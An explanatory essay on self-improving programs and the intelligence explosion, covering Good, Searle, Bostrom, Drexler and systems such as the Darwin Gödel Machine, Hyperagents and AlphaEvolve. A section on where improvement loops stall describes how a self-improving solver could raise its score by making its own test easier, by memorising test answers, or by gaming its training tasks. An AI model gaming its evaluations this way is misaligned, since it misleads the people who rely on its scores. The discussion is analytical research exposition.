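# Self-improving problem solvers, strong AI and the intelligence explosion

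## Problem solvers, strong AI and the intelligence explosion defined

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design successively better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He thought the process would start with a machine that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. A more limited program might also start it, one that resembles a person in little except its ability to solve problems, including how to improve its own code. Whether that would be enough depends on exactly what the program can do.

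A problem solver, here called the solver, is a program that accepts any problem whose proposed answers a computer can score with a number, without human judgment. For example, a computer can score a school timetable by counting the clashes, and a sorting routine by checking that its output is in order and then timing it. It can also check a mathematical proof written in a language that a proof checker can read. The solver returns the best-scoring answer it has found when its computing time runs out. Improving the solver's own source code is also a problem of this kind. Somebody supplies a few hundred test problems, defines the score of any version of the solver as its average result on them, and asks the solver for a version that scores higher.

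The solver has no goals of its own. It is idle between problems, and after returning a timetable it does nothing to get the school to adopt it. It also cannot work on a problem that nobody has stated. If a teacher complains that the children are tired in the afternoons, someone has to suspect the timetable and write a score that penalises double mathematics after lunch before the solver can work on the problem.

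Researchers wanted to build such a program early on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) recounts in *Superintelligence* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, often regarded as the start of AI as a field, described machines that would solve problems then reserved for humans "and improve themselves". A year later, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation. Its user described a problem as a set of objects and the operations that could change them, with a starting point and a goal. The program looked for an operation that would narrow the difference between the starting point and the goal. If that operation could not yet be applied, making it applicable became a subgoal. The method was general because it contained nothing specific to any subject.

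It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but could not solve real-world problems, because the number of possible sequences of steps grew too fast. Bostrom illustrates this growth with theorem proving by exhaustive search. In a system with five axioms and one rule of inference, there are 3,125 combinations to check for a five-line proof and about 8.9 × 10^34 for a fifty-line proof. People also had to describe each problem in terms of objects and operations before the program could start searching. With the solver, they must specify how to tell a better answer from a worse one but not how to find it, though for many problems specifying what makes an answer better is the hard part.

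### Two meanings of strong AI

Whether the solver would have to be strong AI is an ambiguous question, because the phrase has two meanings. The older one comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), who defined strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* as the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, and Searle did not object to it. Neither label depends on how much the computer can do. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, some of them set in restaurants. If a man in a story was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could infer that he had not eaten it. Supporters of strong AI in Searle's sense held that a machine with this modest skill understood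 the story.

The later meaning of "strong AI" is about ability. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field whom Bostrom quotes, used "strong AI" for the attempt to "mechanize human-level intelligence" and "weak AI" for providing aids to human thought. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, uses "general AI" and "strong AI" interchangeably.

The two meanings are independent. A program that truly understood three stories about hamburgers, and could do nothing else, would be strong AI in Searle's sense but not in Nilsson's. A program that did every job in a research laboratory without understanding any of it would be strong AI only in Nilsson's sense.

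Searle's argument against strong AI, as he defines it, is the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the incoming symbols a story and questions, and the outgoing symbols answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding.

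The solver's performance cannot settle this question. The solver produces only an answer with a score attached, and Searle's argument already allows for answers as good as one likes. A higher score therefore does not affect his argument, and it does not help his opponents, whose case rests on something else. One of their replies is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does understand. Searle responds that the man could memorise everything, leaving no system outside him, and would still understand nothing. Some readers may find this response too quick, but the two sides disagree about what understanding is, since they already agree about the room's output.

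Searle grants that if a robot behaved like a person over a large range of situations, people would be right to credit it with mental states, "pending some reason not to". Learning that a formal program accounted for its behaviour would be such a reason, and everyone knows this about the solver from the start.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (1993) discusses the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, which he calls the Singularity. He counts Searle among the critics of machine sapience and suggests that, if the critique is valid, people might never automate the design work behind better hardware, and progress would level off. This does not follow from Searle's argument. A room whose answers match a native speaker's could, with another set of rules, produce chip designs that match an engineer's, and the chips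 would run just as fast even if nobody in the room understood them. Perhaps no such set of rules exists, but Searle's argument gives no reason to think so. The later sense of "strong AI", a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, is therefore the one relevant to an explosion, and the term has that meaning from here on unless Searle's name is attached.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's superintelligence

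*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

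Better than what, though? The inference needs the answer "better than itself", and there is a way to get it. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine lay within the reach of human designers. It surpasses human designers. It should therefore be able to reach something that they could not, a machine better than the one they built. The same step then starts again from the new machine. Each round, however, uses two assumptions that the definition does not supply: that a better machine remains to be found, and that finding it has not become harder faster than the designers have become more able. "Unquestionably" is too strong a word for an argument with those two gaps in it. (Later writers also disagree about how fast the gains must come before the word "explosion" fits.)

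Good had weak grounds for expecting that machines could surpass human intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation for that figure. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Until one was built, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together. His best-known remark is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

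Six years earlier, his *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) required less of the machine that starts the explosion, which only had to be "good enough" for people to put it to work designing a better one. The 1965 machine must handle ordinary language with great facility, translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. The solver plainly fails the 1965 definition but might meet the 1959 condition, which is about skill at one job.

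Superintelligence is the usual name for what an intelligence explosion would lead to, but it is a separate idea from the explosion itself. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Wikipedia reports a shorter definition from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which a superintelligence is any intellect whose thinking is far better than people's in nearly every area of interest. IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* points out that this breadth is essential because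 it excludes systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks.

Neither version mentions designing machines. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and an intelligence explosion is one way of reaching it, possibly quickly. Experts whom Bostrom cites were less sure than Good that it would happen quickly. They gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and a 75% chance that it would arrive within thirty. Bostrom himself thought an early arrival was more likely than they did.

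The solver is not superintelligent by the 1998 definition, however high its scores, at least while general wisdom has no score that a machine can check. Wikipedia also records a looser usage, in which a translation program or an engineering assistant can be superintelligent without being an agent that acts in the world. The solver could qualify under this looser usage.

### Four properties that come apart

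Good imagined a machine that does every kind of intellectual work and designs its own successors, setting off ever faster progress. Vinge adds that no such machine would be humankind's tool, which implies that it would have purposes of its own. These descriptions combine four properties: breadth of tasks, the ability to improve itself, agency (choosing and carrying out steps in the world towards a goal) and accelerating progress. They need separating because it is easy to argue for one and conclude another. Real systems have had each property without the other three.

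An evolutionary search program keeps a population of candidate answers, makes new ones by altering and recombining the old, and carries only the better-scoring ones into the next round. Bostrom notes that such programs can produce efficient solutions to a very wide range of problems, sometimes solutions no engineer would have thought of. In practice, the search wanders or gets stuck unless someone finds a good way to encode the candidates. The candidates improve over thousands of rounds, but the search procedure stays as its programmer wrote it. The program takes no action beyond returning an answer, and its results don't make the next search faster.

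TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program, is an example of self-improvement. By 1992 it had reached championship level by repeatedly playing against itself and learning from the results. It could only play backgammon, and its moves affected only the game. Getting better at backgammon did not make it better at devising methods of learning, so its gains could not lead to ever faster progress.

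The trading programs of the 2010 "Flash Crash" had agency. On 6 May of that year, a large fund's program was selling futures contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. At the lowest point the market had lost a trillion dollars, most of which it soon recovered. No person chose the individual trades. Bostrom, who describes the crash, calls the programs "not particularly intelligent or sophisticated". They followed rules their programmers had given them and did not get better at trading as they traded.

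Accelerating progress is the property that people most easily mistake for the others. Vinge quotes a recollection of John von Neumann talking about the ever accelerating progress of technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history, but notes that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect. Computer chips are an example of ordinary progress. When Bostrom wrote about them in the late 1990s, the doubling time of processor speed had fallen from two years to eighteen months, and perhaps to twelve on the newest figures. (It had also been about a year at the very beginning, so the acceleration was not steady.) A chip performs no task until someone programs it, has no goal, and does not design the next chip. About 400 engineers designed the next chip, and the industry's research budget of $20 to $30 billion a year had been growing too. Acceleration that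 people sustain by adding money and staff differs from an intelligence explosion in a program like the solver, which would have to keep accelerating with both fixed.

The solver is self-improving by definition. It covers a wide range of tasks, but only those with a score, and it has no agency. We can't settle by definition whether its progress would accelerate, because that depends on how much an improved version gains from revising its own code again.

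## How a problem solver improves itself

The solver improves itself in a loop. It proposes a change to its source code, runs the changed version on the test problems, keeps that version only if it scores higher, and starts again from whichever version it kept. Suppose the current version averages 61 points on three hundred problems and loses a lot of time repeating calculations. A version that stores old results gets through more of its search before the computing time runs out and averages 63, so the solver keeps it. So far the solver has done nothing special, since it could have made the same improvement to somebody else's timetabling program.

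In the next turn of the loop, the 63-point version proposes the revisions. The search for better code also has a time limit, so storing results may help this version find a third one sooner. But storing results could help a great deal with timetables and not at all with code. The solver gets better at improving itself only to the extent that its test measures the skill needed for its next revision.

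Many programs change themselves, but most have nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts them into three levels. Self-modification changes the code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to evade detection software. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task but leaves the underlying algorithm much the same. His main example is evolutionary search, whose gains he expects to shrink quickly once it has found the easy ones. Recursive self-improvement requires each new version to be better than the original at producing later versions, and it can replace the whole algorithm several times. Buying more memory does not count as recursive self-improvement, but engineering a faster kind of memory would.

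Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. This makes the most disputed claim part of the definition. From here on, recursive self-improvement means only that each improved system helps produce the next improvement, whether the gains grow or shrink.

An optimising compiler translates programs into a form the machine can run and also makes them faster. Yampolskiy suggests that running one on its own source code might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. This is probably because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the slow one, only sooner, so little is left to improve on the second pass. The compiler has become more efficient, since it does the same work with less computing, but it is no better at finding improvements.

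### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, sets the highest standard for accepting a change. The machine searches for a proof that replacing its present code with new code would raise its expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how it makes the switch only when it has the proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the rewrite may extend to the proof-search machinery itself. The machine can therefore change any part of its software, and no switch lowers expected utility, provided that the formal description of the machine and its surroundings is correct.

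A proof would give a much stronger guarantee than the solver has, because it would cover every situation the formal description allows for. A rise from 61 to 63 shows only that the new version did better on those three hundred problems.

Finding the proof is the hard part. Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that try every string of source code, up to some length, until they find one with a proof that it is an improvement. Such a search is sure to find a better program if one exists, but no real computer could finish it. The number of candidate proofs grows too quickly with length, which is also why the early theorem provers failed, and a useful theorem about a large program would need a proof far longer than fifty lines.

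Faster computers would not remove another difficulty. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an extra tool for running tests would help a programming assistant built on a language model. The answer depends on how the model was trained, and a tool that works well in one setup may confuse the assistant in another. Nobody can derive the answer from axioms, so somebody has to add the tool and see whether it helps.

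### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and their colleagues built such a system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps the idea of a program rewriting its own code but relies on test results instead of proof. It starts from a single coding agent, a program that lets a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text that can write both prose and code) read, write and run code, with the model choosing each step. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model when modifying itself.

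In each iteration, the system selects an agent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be selected, but every agent has some chance. The system uses the agent's test logs to decide what feature to add next, and the agent adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on ten programming tasks to check that it still works, and on fifty more if it passes. In the main experiment, a copy that ranked among the two best so far was tested on 200 tasks in total. Any copy that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

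Keeping worse versions helped the system improve. In the main run, agents at the fourth and fifty-sixth turns scored below their parents, but the system later built on those lines to produce an agent that beat all its predecessors. The solver in the opening example would have discarded both agents because it keeps only changes that raise the score.

After eighty turns, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, where an agent has to make requested changes to existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of mostly smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent built for it by people and checked by the SWE-bench team. On Polyglot they did far better than Aider, a well-known hand-built agent. The changes were the kind a competent programmer would make. The agents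 began to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved agents had become better at making improvements or the system had just tried a lot of changes. They ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its successors, wrote every modification. Its scores rose early and then levelled off, while the full system's kept rising. This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement in the plain sense. They also ran a version without the archive, which always built on the latest working agent, and in that version a bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks.

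The new tools and working methods also helped with other models and on another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

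This was slow, with one SWE-bench run taking about two weeks. Since two turns of the loop ran in parallel, the generation time, meaning the time for one full turn, was roughly eight hours. The agents never changed their language model. They could in principle rewrite the scripts that train it, but the researchers left that for later because training a model takes so much computation.

### Hyperagents and other successors

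The Darwin Gödel Machine works because its test and its method of self-improvement both consist of coding. An agent that writes better code gets a better score and is also better at rewriting agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that if the test were poetry, writing better poems would not make the agent better at editing its own source code. They also point out that people had written the procedure that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve. It was designed for coding, and the agents could not alter it.

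A hyperagent is a single editable program made up of a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The researchers combined this design with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and tested it on two tasks that don't measure coding skill. Each run evolved agents for both tasks together. One task was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, while the best evolved agents reached a median accuracy of 0.71 on unseen papers over five runs. A human-built reviewing program scored 0.63. The other task was to write reward formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot to move, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the meta agent fixed, the median scores on the two tasks were only 0.0 and 0.213.

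The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both tasks. When the researchers rewrote its fixed procedure by hand for each task, it scored 0.59 and 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' scores. These results suggest that the editable meta agent saved a person the work of adapting the system to a new subject. They do not show that the program improves itself better than a person could.

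A transfer test gives the most direct evidence on whether these systems get better at improving themselves. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped their meta agents from changing further, and gave each fifty turns to build a grader for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain in accuracy was 0.63, compared with zero for the original meta agent given the same number of turns. Transferring only the meta agent produced almost the same gain (0.62), while transferring only the task agent produced little (0.10). The meta agents had mostly acquired good record-keeping. They had written code to track scores from one version to the next and to store notes on what had gone wrong.

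The starting graders again scored zero because their output was in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. In a longer run of two hundred turns, with self-modification switched back on, the transferred agents reached 0.64 and agents starting from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. The head start shortened the improvement process but hardly raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

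The case for calling this the strongest successor of 2026 rests on how much of the loop the program can edit and on the range of tasks it has worked on. Its gains in coding scores were only comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Other successors change other parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This measure makes sense if finding agents that produce good descendants matters more than finding agents that perform well themselves.

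### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is closer to the solver in range, because it works on any problem whose solutions a computer can score and edits whatever program the user gives it. The user supplies a starting program, with marks around the parts that may change, and a function that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). If the problem is to find the largest possible graph with some property, the function runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size.

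The system then draws some earlier programs from a database and puts them and their scores into a prompt for a language model. The model writes an edit, the scoring function runs on the edited program, and the result goes into the database. In the 2025 version, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 and can also be used as a building block for larger grids. AlphaEvolve's method is of the same type, works for complex numbers and needs 48, the first such improvement in 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard optimisation routine and reached the successful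 version after fifteen changes. On a selection of more than fifty other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve the computing system that trains the models it runs on. According to Google Cloud, a better way of scheduling jobs in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and a 23% speed-up of one kernel, a small routine that runs over and over during training, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Any further savings would have to come from other parts of the system.

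A year later Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and that one of its circuit designs was being built into the chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data, which had previously taken people months. These are the company's accounts of its own product. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

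AlphaEvolve therefore improves something it depends on, but only with people's help. It saves computing time, and people decide what to do with the savings, train a new Gemini, and put the new model into AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues found that the system does better as its language model gets better, so a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve in turn. Yampolskiy would call this indirect, because people make some of the changes. A 1% cut in training time also makes the same model cheaper to produce without making it more capable, much like the compiler that got faster but found nothing new.

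The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Where the loops stall

The four designs differ most in what they leave alone.

| Part of the system | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Not part of the design | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed during a run; people replace it later |
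| Code that does the task | Can change | Can change | Can change | The user's program changes |
| Code that proposes changes | Can change | Can change, except for the step that chooses what to improve | Can change | Fixed, apart from some instructions in the prompts |
| Choice of which version to build on | Only one version at a time | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
| Scoring test | People supply the utility function | Fixed | Fixed | The user writes it |
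| Hardware | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed during a run; some results go into later chips |

A part that the system can't change limits progress once the other parts are as good as it allows. The Darwin Gödel Machine took eighty turns to get from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. Replacing its language model with a newer one then raised the evolved agent's score to 59.5% with no further turns, an improvement the loop could not have made itself. The hyperagents reached similar final scores with and without a head start, as would be expected if their frozen model also set a ceiling, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

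If a problem solver could change every part of itself, including the test that scores it, the quickest way to raise its score would be to make the test easier. Something outside the self-improvement loop therefore has to stay fixed for "better" to mean anything, but whatever stays fixed also limits which improvements the solver can find.

A score can still be misleading when nobody tampers with the test. If a timetable's score counts only clashes, an empty timetable wins because it has none, and someone has to notice and add a rule that every class gets its lessons. A version of the solver that only stored the answers to its few hundred test problems would get full marks and be useless for anything else. The Polyglot results show a milder form of this problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the fifty tasks that steered the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while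 the starting agent had scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain did not carry over.

To guard against gaming, the hyperagent experiments kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach, though Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent can still game the tasks it trains on. AlphaEvolve's scoring function for matrix multiplication rounds every entry to a whole or half number before checking it, so that a method that is only nearly correct cannot pass. Getting such details right is a large part of the work, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Problems that need experiments by hand have no such scoring function, and Novikov and colleagues put them outside the system's scope.

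A change that makes a solver better at one task can also make it worse at another. Yampolskiy raises this as a problem for general-purpose software, because a new version that is better at some things and worse at others may not be an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that a system trained only on Python tasks was slightly better at Python, but worse at other languages, than one trained on all the languages. The hyperagents' stored notes show the same problem within a single task. One version judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many good ones. Two versions after a better-balanced one, the agent had been overcorrected so far that it accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Only the average score over many tasks counts for the solver, and that average hides these trade-offs.

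### The bootstrap fallacy

Long before any of these systems existed, sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could go on improving itself without limit. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces the term to decades of failed attempts to build a program that learns to learn. Systems that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and general systems "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The programs that came closest were Douglas Lenat's AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and his Eurisko, which could also work on its own rules of thumb. Both did well for a while and then stalled.

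Besides the record of failure, sceptics can point to a trade-off in learning. Every learner needs some bias about which answers to try first, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but reduces the range of things it can learn. A learner fast enough to be useful would therefore be too narrow to improve forever. Animals seem to confirm this, since chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it.

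Hall accepts that the pattern holds for the machines people had built, but not that it holds for all possible machines. He asks whether a learner above some threshold of ability can improve without limit. He cites evolution as evidence, since by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds the scientific community stronger evidence. Any one scientist has a fixed set of biases and dies before correcting most of them. But the community contains many people with different biases, some of whom turn out to be right, and there is no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. Hall argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can build one that works like a whole community of scientists.

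The argument is a good one against the claim that open-ended improvement is impossible. It is weaker as a forecast. Science has had a growing supply of people and money, and nobody knows how far it would have got with both fixed. (The absence of a visible upper bound is also not the same as the absence of a bound.)

Today's systems answer part of the sceptics' case. One program started at 20% and reached the level of the best open hand-built agent, so it did not stall at a disappointingly low level, and the comparison runs show that self-modification contributed to the improvement. Its archive keeps different lines of work going, including unpromising ones, and the program makes less progress without it. Hall credits the scientific community with doing the same on a larger scale. All these systems now depend on programming skill, whereas Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries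 and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then so backward.

But the sceptics mainly doubted that improvement could continue without limit, and runs of eighty or two hundred turns cannot refute that. These runs also relied on a language model that people had trained at great expense outside the loop, which AM and Eurisko did not have. The agents in an archive may work differently, but they all share that model and its biases. The new systems may be able to keep improving where the older ones stalled, or they may just start from a much higher level and stall at a higher one. To find out, somebody would have to let a system retrain its own model over many generations and see whether the gains continue.

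Hall thought that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Among other things, such a community finds problems that nobody had thought of and argues about what counts as a good answer. The solver cannot do either, so if Hall is right, people would have to keep supplying new problems and better tests for it to keep improving.

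## The argument that strong AI is not needed

Good argued that a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. He did not argue that nothing less would be enough. A match is enough to start a forest fire, but lightning can start one too. Good's argument therefore does not show that an explosion must wait for strong AI.

His reasoning also makes little use of the machine's breadth. The step from each machine to a better one depends only on the ability to design machines, not on other abilities such as poetry or translation. Later writers often required only this design ability, without remarking on the change. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes a typical case from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), whose feedback loop starts once people have built an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI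 design". The AI need not be good at anything else, but Muehlhauser and Salamon do assume that it has goals that may lead it to improve itself.

Good's argument leaves room for a starting point weaker than strong AI, but it doesn't show that one would be enough. A spreadsheet, for example, is weaker than strong AI, and nobody expects it to start an intelligence explosion. Someone has to name a set of abilities that falls short of strong AI and explain how it could keep the cycle of improvement going. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has tried to do this in detail.

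### AI research as a collection of tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the way AI improves now. Many people work on it, each doing part of the job, and they pass their results to one another. His argument has five steps:

1. AI research and development consists of many technical tasks that are loosely coupled, so people working on one task can use the results of another without being able to do it themselves.
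2. None of these tasks requires competence at everything.
3. Specialised AI systems can therefore take over the tasks one at a time.
4. Every task that AI takes over speeds up the next round of AI research, including research on how to automate the tasks that remain.
5. The loop can therefore close without any system that modifies itself or acts as an agent.

The tasks he lists include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), searching for better network architectures, and designing chips. A good chip designer may have no idea how to write a benchmark. Turning research into products adds tasks such as asking clients what they want, building and testing prototypes, and looking after customers.

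Researchers had begun to automate some of this work before 2019. Drexler cites programs from 2017 that searched for good training settings, new rules for adjusting a neural network during training, and new arrangements of a network's parts. A person first had to define the range of options to search. Drexler expected that job, along with fundamentally new ideas, to depend on human insight for some time. He still thought narrow automation could greatly speed up research, because much of the work is testing how a new part behaves alongside the old ones.

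Suppose one program finds a better training rule. Engineers use the rule to train a second program, which finds a good network architecture. They build the next coding assistant on that architecture, and the assistant saves time for the people working on training rules. Each program returns its result and stops. None of them changes itself, and the self-improvement doesn't happen at any single step. The process is still recursive self-improvement in the plain sense, but it improves AI technology as a whole.

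Much of this work would suit the solver, though it could not find out what a client wants. A training rule can be scored by how well a network performs after training with it, and a chip layout can also be scored. The solver could take on such tasks one by one, as people stated them, without ever receiving its own source code as a problem.

Drexler thinks that building one program that improves itself would be no simpler than automating a whole field piece by piece, because drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify what is inside. A program capable of open-ended self-improvement would have to contain the equivalent of an entire AI research operation. It would be even harder to build because it would also have to be tightly integrated, run without supervision and act in the world. Self-improvement in isolation also has a practical disadvantage, which is that each system has less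 experience to learn from. The makers of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, and train the next version centrally, whereas a car that could improve only itself would have only its own miles to learn from.

His argument about timing is harder to dismiss. In the usual story of a runaway AI, the machine becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at everything else, including strategy and persuasion. At that earlier stage, its developers have a powerful tool for AI research. They would presumably use it, as they used its weaker predecessors, so research would speed up before any all-round agent existed. On this view, an intelligence explosion could produce strong AI agents but would not be caused by them.

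Drexler also argues more briefly that AI will eventually be able to automate all human tasks, and the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI will eventually be able to automate those too. This argument is valid, but it does not show that strong AI is unnecessary. If the last research task could not be automated until every other human task had been, AI research would become fully automated only when strong AI arrived. Only the claim that research tasks need particular skills, and not universal competence, rules this out, so the case that strong AI is not needed depends mostly on that claim.

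Under this argument, an intelligence explosion may still lead to strong AI. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a pool of programs that can together do any task, including developing new services. He says that "comprehensive" here effectively means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. A complete pool would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, so it would be strong AI if a pool of programs counts as a machine. However, the loop can start with just the part of the pool that does AI research.

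### What language models changed

Drexler had pictured specialised programs that each provided one service. A month after his report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and within a few years a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023, Drexler wrote that the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had expected, but that his general picture of AI development still fitted. Companies adapted one broad model to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and its breadth made this easier. Among the uses of AI in AI research, he was most struck by language models that produced training data for other language models.

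In 2019 he had argued that building one agent with broad abilities would be harder than coordinating many specialists. He later accepted that language models, which combine broad abilities in one system, weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He now thought that general agents would be easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them.

His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a cycle of self-improvement that is already under way, with people still taking part. One example is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a computer needs formulas for how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors. Researchers used to derive these formulas by hand for each family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Theano and later programs automated the derivation, which let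 far more people work on neural networks. Another example is the choice of training settings. Researchers once trained a full model for every combination on a grid, sometimes thousands of them. Newer methods choose their trials more carefully and often reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten.

Theano has almost none of the properties that people associate with an intelligence explosion. It has no goals or knowledge of the world and cannot choose which network to train, but it had a large effect on AI research. The essay concedes that removing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, whereas removing all of them would be revolutionary. It does not estimate how much faster AI research has become overall, so its examples show that the feedback exists but not how strong it is.

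### Engelbart and the UberTool company

People hoped that better tools would help them make still better tools long before machine learning. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a plan at the Stanford Research Institute for making people more effective at intellectual work, and treated a person and his tools as one system to improve together. A year later, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he defined the aim as increasing someone's capability "to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and derive solutions. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* describes the 1962 report as including a strategy for "bootstrapping". If teams learned to work much better, every other effort would benefit, including the effort to improve how teams work.

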